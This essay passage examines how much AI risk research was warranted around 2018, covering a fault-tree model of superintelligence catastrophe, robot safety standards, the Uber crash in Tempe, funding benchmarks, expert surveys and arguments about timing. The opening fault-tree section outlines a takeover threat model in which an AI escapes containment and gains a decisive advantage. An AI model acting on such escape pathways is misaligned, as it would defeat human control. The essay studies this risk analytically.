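*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a method borrowed from nuclear power engineering. A fault tree starts with a disaster, called the top event, and works back to its causes. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur, while any one of those joined by an OR gate is enough. In this model, the top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and it happens only if six conditions all hold.

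| Condition | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| An AI can improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence | 0.5 |
| People build the AI that starts this process | 0.5 |
| Containment fails | 0.6 |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | 0.4 |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 0.8 |
| Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | 0.9 |

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. They treated each condition as simply true or false, because they thought that many of the quantities were highly uncertain and would take much more research to estimate. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the calculation works. If each is the probability that a condition holds given that those above it do, the probability of catastrophe is

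0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.043,

or about 4 per cent. Halving any of the six halves the result. The tree also shows where a precaution would act. A board that reviews risky projects could make the second condition less likely, and safety research could do the same for the fourth.

Treating the conditions as unrelated can easily make such a calculation wrong, because a laboratory careless enough to let containment fail has probably also been careless about goals. If the chance of unsafe goals after a containment failure is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the result doubles to almost 9 per cent.

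The choice of gate can matter even more. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they explain that the AI gains a decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent and nobody contains it, which describes an AND gate. If the two failures are independent and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, an OR gate gives

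1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7,

while an AND gate gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. They deliberately marked two other gates "AND/OR?", because it wasn't clear which precautions would be enough to make an AI's goals safe.

The model was useful in 2018 because it exposed such disagreements. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, then attempted a first quantitative analysis and found that differences between experts could greatly change the estimated risk. The evidence is still thin. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that experts often guess at the probability of catastrophe because there is little to measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk as hard to use for setting risk thresholds or choosing between precautions.

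### Factory robots

Engineers who worked on robot safety had much better evidence. A robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, in January 1979. Larry Layne, a government researcher on workplace safety, later found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. By 2018 engineers had an international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that work beside people with no fence between them. These documents cover stopping distances and injuries, so it isn't surprising that Prates and colleagues found hardly any ethics words in titles at robotics conferences.

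One of the methods in the 2016 specification limits the force of a collision. Its limits draw on experiments in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a device against 100 volunteers, at 29 points on the body, until it began to hurt. To turn a force into a speed, the specification treats the body as a spring. The energy of the collision, ½μv², compresses the spring, which stores F²/(2k). Setting these equal gives

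v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H).

F is the greatest permitted force and k the stiffness of the body part. The effective masses of the robot and the body part are m_R and m_H. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the specification's values give these speeds for a brief blow:

| Body part | F (newtons) | k (newtons per metre) | m_H (kilograms) | Greatest speed (metres per second) |
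|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 | 25,000 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Hand | 280 | 75,000 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

The robot may move faster near a hand because a hand is light and gives way. Separate limits on pressure can require lower speeds, especially if the robot has sharp edges.

This kind of protection works even if the robot does not recognise a person. If a safety controller keeps the arm below 0.54 metres per second, a blow to the chest stays within the limit whatever the worker does and whatever the main program's goal. Engineers had named the problem, measured it, tested a remedy and put it to use.

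But they had solved a narrow problem. The standards assume that somebody assesses a particular machine in a particular workplace and lists the foreseeable hazards. Such an assessment is difficult for a robot whose behaviour changes as it learns, or one that meets children and dogs in the street. And no limit on contact force can make it safe for a two-tonne car to hit someone at 40 miles per hour. The car has to avoid the collision, so its sensors and software must identify what is ahead and predict how it will move.

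### The Uber crash of March 2018

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe failed at this. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

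| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
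| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car had had enough room to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. From about 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), the brakes would take 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car would cover about 26 metres in that time and slow to 15.1 metres per second. It would then need another

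15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres,

which makes 42 metres in all. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was still 74 metres away. At 1.2 seconds, when the system finally recognised the danger, it had about 22 metres left.

The system then waited another second, because Uber had programmed a delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. During the delay, the system would check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but it did not warn her when the delay began. When the delay ended, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

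The system had reported no sensor or equipment failures during the trip, but the main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. ISO/PAS 21448, a specification for hazards in systems that work as designed but have limited abilities, came out only in January 2019. To that extent, the crash exposed a gap in robot safety engineering.

Other failures had little to do with missing research. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Psychologists had studied this problem for decades. Uber had nevertheless cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. Its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.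 Uber also kept Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever its self-driving system was in control.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake even when that would only make a collision less severe. It also restored Volvo's emergency braking. None of these changes needed a scientific breakthrough. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

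Federal rules also did not require Uber to show that its precautions were adequate before it tested on public roads. The government had published three versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but the NTSB found that they provided no way to evaluate a driving system. It also criticised Arizona's oversight. In December 2019, almost 21 months after Herzberg's death, the NTSB formally recommended that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, introduce a requirement for companies that test prototype automated vehicles (NHTSA, 2020).

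## Deciding how much would have been enough

A small research field is too small only if more work in it would have been worth doing. Very few people study smallpox today, for example, and nobody calls that a failure, because the disease no longer infects anyone. People who judged AI risk research inadequate around 2018 needed a standard for how much was enough, but they often didn't state it. Four standards are in use: a fixed share of all AI research, the share that other new technologies received, the opinion of AI researchers, and a comparison of costs and benefits. They lead to quite different conclusions about 2018.

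### A third of the budget

The best-known proposal for a share of spending came after 2018. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include several of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, and *Science* published it in May 2024. This work includes making systems robust, explaining their decisions, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending against misuse, so the one-third figure has to be compared with risk research in the broad sense.

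The earlier estimates for 2018 were about $3 billion for capability research and $110 million to $190 million for broad risk research, which puts risk research at 3.5 to 6 per cent of the total. With capability spending unchanged, risk research would have needed $1.5 billion to make up a third of the total, 8 to 14 times what it got. The $17 million spent on AI safety in the narrow sense was about 0.6 per cent.

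Bengio and colleagues based the one-third figure on the size of the danger and on estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety, not on the cost of solving any particular problem. One objection is that a fixed share of spending doesn't reflect how hard the problems are. If a company doubles its spending on processors, its safety target rises too, even if the safety problems are no harder. Some problems also need little money. The mathematics of shutdown described in the last section mostly needed a few good mathematicians.

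One argument for setting the target as a share of research spending is that nobody can estimate the cost of solving a problem whose solution is unknown. Bengio and colleagues admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve these problems in time. A share is at least easy to state, and the amount it requires grows automatically as companies spend more to build more powerful systems.

Newer proposals set shares of computing power instead of money, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it promised 20 per cent for alignment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to set minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. In Gan's model, a laboratory starts by giving 50 per cent of its computing to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Moving computing from customers to safety,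 mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' normal use.

These probabilities follow from assumptions about risk, as Gan says, so they are not forecasts. The model is more useful for testing the objection about difficulty. In the simulations, committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside, except when safety work also advances capability.

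That exception covers a lot of research. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give examples of capability work that improves safety and safety work that improves capability. Training a model on large amounts of general data makes it both more accurate and more robust. Training it on human feedback, which began largely as safety work, can also increase general ability, because people prefer cleverer models. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure improvement both on a safety test and in general capability, and to aim for a better ratio of safety to capability.

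The main example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a system was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra 2 points of accuracy normally bring 1 extra point of anomaly detection. A method that adds 4 points of detection and leaves accuracy unchanged makes the classifier safer than it would otherwise have been. A second method that adds 4 points of detection and 8 of accuracy gets the same score on the safety test, but ordinary capability research would have produced the same gain.

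A company could spend a third of its budget on projects of the second kind and barely change the balance. If half the broad risk research of 2018 was like this, the useful share falls from 3.5–6 per cent to about 2–3 per cent. Some researchers reply that they need more capable systems to study the dangers of such systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without them, and that other people will advance capability anyway. Their comparison works only where both sides can be measured, so it cannot be used to assess a theory of AGI goals or a study of arms control.

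### What other technologies received

A less arbitrary share might come from precedent. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its American funders set aside part of the money to study its ethical, legal and social implications, such as whether insurers might refuse people with risky genes. These funders, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, spent 3 to 5 per cent of their yearly genome budgets on this.

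Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, is a closer match for technical safety, because the worry was that tiny particles might poison people or wildlife. For 2006, the US government reported spending $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety research, about 3 per cent of a nanotechnology budget of $1.3 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the 119 projects behind this figure and reported in 2008 that 22 of them, which received roughly a fifth of the money, were not mainly about nanotechnology's risks. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards.

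The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, used a stricter test that counted only projects aimed mainly at the risks. These came to $13 million, or 1 per cent of the budget. The official share later rose above 5 per cent, but in 2005 the group Environmental Defense had already asked for at least $100 million a year, which would have been about 8 per cent.

The broad estimate for AI in 2018, 3.5 to 6 per cent of spending, would match both precedents. But it is loose, like the government's estimate for nanotechnology, because it is based on every article that ETO's classifier labelled as safety research. If a strict review cut it to about a third, as happened with the nanotechnology figure, AI risk research would have received between 1 and 2 per cent. AI ethics alone probably fell short of the genome project's 3 to 5 per cent, judging by its small share of papers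 at the general AI conferences.

These precedents record what officials agreed to pay, which may have been too little. The United States did not ban genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008, five years after the genome project ended, so spending 3 to 5 per cent on research did not bring quick protection. The answer also depends largely on the choice of precedent. Testing in people whether a drug is safe and works takes up well over half the direct cost of developing a new medicine. By that standard, AI fell far short in 2018, as did the genome project and nanotechnology.

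Precedents are still useful as a minimum. The dangers of nanotechnology were also largely hypothetical in 2006, yet Congress had funded research on them. A field that receives less than that gets unusually little attention, even by governments' modest standards. AI safety in the narrow sense clearly received less. For the broad sense, the answer depends on how strictly one counts.

### What machine-learning researchers wanted

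The people who build AI systems might know better than officials how much safety work those systems need. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at the NIPS or ICML conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted in May and June 2016, 352 (21 per cent) replied.

One survey question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it did at the time. The survey defined AI safety research as work aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Examples included making algorithms easier to interpret for safety reasons, formal verification, and work on long-term existential risks.

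| Answer in 2016 | Share |
|---|---|
| Much less | 5% |
| Less | 6% |
| About the same | 41% |
| More | 35% |
| Much more | 12% |

Just under half of the respondents wanted more research, four times as many as wanted less. The sample may lean towards junior researchers, since respondents had an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for a sample of people who didn't reply. Grace and colleagues consider the differences between the groups small. They also left the survey's subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to answer.

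Respondents gave much less support to the narrow kind of safety research. The survey included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70 per cent thought it pointed to an at least moderately important problem. But 63 per cent said that working on this problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only 8 per cent said it was more valuable. The 2016 survey therefore supports more risk research in general, but not the claim that narrow safety research was the part that most needed people.

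*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a second survey, which drew replies from 524 researchers in autumn 2019. It found that 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 47 per cent in the earlier survey. The paper warns that the rise may come from different definitions. The later survey described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose.

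The wording of the question may matter less than this suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which some respondents saw the older definition and others saw a different version of the question. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Of 1,329 respondents, 70 per cent wanted safety to have higher priority, almost the same proportion as in 2022.

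These answers don't show how much more research people wanted. A researcher who wants twice as much safety research ticks the same box as one who wants a hundred times as much. The question also asks about priority relative to the present, so the baseline changes over time. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences grew fivefold between 2019 and 2023, yet about 70 per cent of respondents still wanted more. Perhaps they thought the danger had grown just as fast, or perhaps they were expressing a general attitude with little idea of how much research existed.

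These respondents may also be the wrong experts to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Safety specialists know the concepts, but they chose the subject because they think it matters, and they would benefit from more funding for it. A broad survey at least avoids that conflict of interest, because most of its respondents would gain nothing from a shift of money towards safety.

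The same series of surveys shows growing concern. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the research group AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. AI Impacts drew its sample from conferences where the leading companies now publish less, so researchers at those companies were probably under-represented.

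### Neglectedness and diminishing returns

Economists would ask how much good the next dollar does and whether it would do more elsewhere. The argument from neglectedness is a rough form of this. It assumes diminishing returns: the first researchers in a field take the most promising problems, so each later one adds less. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending,

benefit = k × ln(spending), so the value of an extra dollar = k / spending.

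An extra dollar then does ten times as much good in a field that spends $17 million as in one that spends $170 million.

An early example is *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. GiveWell found that the two main institutes had budgets of about $1 million each and that few people with machine learning expertise were working on the problem. It also saw signs that the field could use more funding. The Future of Life Institute's first call for proposals had attracted over 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, about 14 times the $7 million it awarded.

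Neglect alone doesn't show that a problem needs more research. Perpetual motion, for example, is neglected because it is impossible. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore consider neglect together with importance (how much risk would disappear if the work succeeded) and tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring). They also list reasons why people might neglect a problem that deserves attention. It may lie outside most researchers' skills, concern rare events or the distant future, or not seem respectable. Several of these reasons applied to AGI safety in 2018. Its tractability was harder to show, because they look for measurable benchmarks and visible progress on them, and the field had little of either.

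Diminishing returns can also limit how much is worth spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb on computer security. Under broad assumptions, an organisation protecting against a weakness should never spend more than about 37 per cent (1/e) of the loss it expects from that weakness, because the last part of the weakness costs the most to remove.

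Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks are different because the value of extra reliability does not fall off steeply. If the yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, civilisation lasts ten times as long on average, and another tenfold cut multiplies its expected lifetime by ten again. This argument covers only the benefits, and each tenfold cut may require far more resources than the one before.

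### Jones's model

The most detailed attempt to calculate a budget is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of people. Jones reasons that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

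His model has a single moment of danger at the end of a period. People can consume their income or spend some of it on lowering the risk. These are his main assumptions:

| Input | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
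| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years' consumption | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None, or one generation |

If people spend X years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X].

The best budget is the one at which a further dollar of spending would reduce the risk by exactly a dollar's worth. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for s, the share of income to spend:

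s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With deliberately low values, the formula gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 per cent.

The full model recommends much more, with a baseline of 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the risk lowers this to 8.3 per cent, and doubling it raises it to 23.2 per cent. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20 per cent of the removable risk, the figure is 7.2 per cent. Giving weight to one future generation raises the baseline to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The average was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

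These percentages appear to be too high, because the model mixes two units. It measures spending against income over the whole ten years but values a life in single years of consumption, so the benefit counts ten times too much. The baseline shows the problem. At average consumption of $56,000, spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, and at $10 million a life that is worth

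0.0033 × $10 million = $33,000.

Gordon and Loeb's ceiling leads to a similar conclusion. Jones values the removable part of the risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Under the ceiling, spending should not exceed 37 per cent of that value, which is 22 per cent of one year's GDP in total, or 2.2 per cent a year over ten years.

With both sides in the same units, any spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar returns more than a dollar:

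ln(1 / (1 − ξ)) × φ × δ₀ × 122 > 1.

The 122 is the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, after allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting. Jones's baseline gives 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 ≈ 0.42, so the first dollar returns 42 cents and the best budget is zero. The next table gives the corrected model's solutions for other values of the two least certain inputs.

| Risk with no spending | One year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | 50% | 80% |
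|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 8.3% of GDP a year | 8.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |

Reasonable people could defend any cell of this table, so the right amount to spend could be anywhere from nothing to a sixth of the economy. In the bottom row, the budget falls when spending becomes very effective, because less money is then needed to achieve most of the possible reduction in risk.

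Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure using a different method. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the low level of risk they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they assume that the payment removes the risk completely. The 10 per cent is therefore the most that a perfect remedy would be worth, and no such remedy was available in 2018.

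### The same calculation for 2018

Jones's model suits a large national programme better than a field of 50 to 70 people. It assumes that removing half of the removable risk costs a year's GDP, and that the first million dollars does hardly more good than the millionth. It therefore leaves out the steep early returns that the argument from neglectedness depends on.

For a small field, it is simpler to ask what extra spending would have had to achieve. About 327 million people lived in the United States in 2018. At $10 million each, their lives were worth $3,270 trillion. Doubling the narrow field's $17 million for ten years would have cost $170 million, and

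$170 million / $3,270 trillion ≈ 1 in 19 million.

Doubling the field was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by at least 1 in 19 million, counting only the lives of Americans alive at the time.

Whether this was plausible depends on the size of the risk. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that such machines would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 0.5 per cent from machines built within the decade. This figure is rough because it combines an average with a median. The table compares it with a sceptic's estimate of one in a million.

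| Yearly spending for ten years | Extra cost | Reduction needed | As a share of a 0.5% risk | As a share of a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 million | $170 million | 1 in 19 million | 0.001% | 5% |
| $170 million | $1.5 billion | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.009% | 47% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 billion | 1 in 220,000 | 0.09% | Impossible |

At a risk of 0.5 per cent, even the largest budget would have justified its cost by removing less than a thousandth of the danger. The sceptic could accept doubling the field, would need great faith in safety research to accept a tenfold increase, and should reject anything near $1.5 billion, the amount implied by Bengio and colleagues' proposal to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

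Many people distrust this kind of reasoning, because nobody can measure a change of 1 in 19 million and supporters of almost any project can claim one. Governments do use the same value of life for small risks, as when they decide whether to improve a road junction, but they can count the crashes afterwards, whereas there was nothing to count for AGI. If the risk was 0.5 per cent, Jones's own assumption about effectiveness implies that $170 million would lower it by only about 1 in 70 million, so on his figures even doubling the field would not have been worth the money.

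A grant could also have increased the danger by speeding up capabilities more than safety. The right budget for such a grant is zero, however large the risk. Other critics thought that almost any work on AGI safety in 2018 would have close to no effect, because nobody yet knew what kind of system they were trying to make safe.

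## Testing the claim that 2018 was too early

Some of the people who expected safety research to achieve almost nothing in 2018 had spent their careers building AI systems and robots. If they were right, the small safety field was about the right size for the time, even if the ratios of papers, people and money look lopsided.

### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known comparison when he told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he explained that people may one day die of pollution on a crowded Mars, but nobody can do useful work on the problem before there is a colony. He said that AI might likewise become dangerous in hundreds or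 thousands of years, but that he did not know "how to productively work on that".

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba cleaning robot, also thought malevolent AI was centuries away. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he called worrying about it "an immense waste of time". A Roomba treats a person in its path like any other obstacle, because it has no concept of people. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need to understand people, form intentions and outdo us with hands or tools, and he did not expect faster computers to supply these abilities. People had built flying machines for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, and that took new mathematics as well as computing power.

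People also didn't know what design AGI would have. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an interview recorded that August, Brooks recalled that backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, was one of perhaps a hundred similar ideas in the 1980s, and that nobody could tell which would succeed. He was fairly sure that something else would be in fashion within a few years. Supporters of safety research admitted this difficulty. Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, warns that people could spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for AGI to use a different design.

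Brooks also expected problems with AI to develop gradually. He thought people would build grumpy and disdainful systems first, then nasty ones, before anyone built an evil superintelligence, so they would notice and change course. On this view, engineers could deal with each fault when it appeared, in a machine they could test.

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, relied on a 2016 survey in which he asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of those who replied, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and a quarter said never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away too distant to foresee. He told the radio station KUOW that people were "really afraid now, and I don't think they should be".

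Toby Ord took the danger seriously, yet he gave a better reason than any of these for putting off most technical research. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay from July 2014, argues that people see distant problems poorly. Early researchers may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, solve something that others would have solved anyway, or struggle without tools that come later. He thought it plausible that specific research had less than a tenth of the value it would have if people did it later. Money can also grow in the meantime, and he reckoned that invested funds might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Together, these figures suggest that a donor who waited could get at least

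10 × 2 = 20

times as much for each dollar. This argument works even if the risk is real, so it is harder to dismiss than the comparison with Mars.

### Why an early start might still pay

Even if AGI is far off, that does not by itself justify delaying safety research, as the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argues. It predicts that human-level AI will arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but says that making it safe would probably take "several decades of research and coordination effort". MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) suggests that Brooks had confused when AGI will arrive with when safety research should start, and assumed that anyone who called the work urgent must think AGI was close.

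The latest sensible date to start the research is the date human-level AI arrives minus the time the research takes. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an expert survey that Ord was already citing in 2014. The median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, so the research had to begin by 2015 if it needed 25 years, or by 2030 if it needed ten. But three of the groups surveyed gave median dates between 2020 and 2023 for a 10 per cent chance, and a ten-year programme begun in 2015 would have finished after all of those dates. The weak point in this calculation is the research time, because "several decades" was a guess by people who wanted the research done.

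Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and still thought the danger deserved work. The survey had no question about danger. An earlier survey that Bostrom used did include one, and more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is one memorable case, and nobody collects the cases in which experts correctly said that something was far off.

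Ord also thought some work should start well before the danger was close, because it is worth more the earlier it happens. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later, and a field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it is corrected early. Research may also have to proceed in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so that hiring more people at the end cannot make up for lost years. Ord was least sure about this argument, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. He also accepted some early technical research, partly to find out whether the risk was credible and partly to win academic respect.

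### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considered the same problem when the date of AGI is uncertain. He compared safety work aimed at AGI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AGI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Almost everyone thought "later" was more likely. But if AGI came soon, few people would have had time to work on its safety, so each person's work would matter more.

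His reasoning rests on the same logarithmic diminishing returns as the argument from neglectedness, which he thinks apply when nobody knows how hard a problem is. This gives

value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = p × n × r,

where p is the probability of "soon" relative to "later". The factor n measures how much better today's researchers can aim at the near problem than at the distant one, and r is how many times more work the distant problem will eventually receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians give

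0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so extra work on the unlikely early scenario was about three times as valuable.

This calculation assumes that work done now does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built another model with the opposite assumption, in which a field grows exponentially and a 1 per cent boost today is still a 1 per cent boost whenever AGI arrives. The future total no longer matters, only the work already done. His colleagues' median estimate was that the distant problem had received three times as much as the near one, which gives

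0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

and makes work for the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two. The inputs were uncertain, since only five people had estimated r, and their estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4 the direct model also favours the later scenario. The models are still a good reply to Ng and Etzioni, because they show that an event unlikely to happen soon can deserve a fair share of the effort now. Cotton-Barratt also suggested why people might neglect such an event. If AGI has a 1 per cent chance of coming soon, someone who spends 20 years preparing for that will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was sound.

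Forethought's later analysis, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, questions giving extra weight to scenarios in which the danger is near, because people would have more time to gather resources and understand the problem if it were further away. It still concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if the danger is 2 to 10 years away.

### Present harms

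Some critics objected to the subject of the research rather than its timing. Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" when they should prepare for lost jobs. The sceptics disagreed about what the real problem was. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes an article in which Brooks listed large-scale job destruction among the things that are "not going to happen".

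Silva makes this objection more broadly, arguing that a focus on catastrophe has distracted politicians and companies from harm that people, especially Black people, already suffer. She found that only 11 per cent of safety papers mention direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Most leading companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. She also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

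In 2018, the narrow field spent too little to have deprived other research of much money. Its spending equalled only 9 to 15 per cent of the estimate for risk research in the broad sense. Moving all of it to fairness research would have helped that work noticeably but not transformed it, and donors who gave to prevent extinction might well not have given to fairness instead. Ethics also kept its share of papers at Silva's ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, while the number of papers nearly tripled. The objection is stronger for political attention, because time a minister spends on superintelligence is not available for problems such as biased welfare software. Political attention is also scarcer than money and harder to measure.

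### How the forecasts turned out

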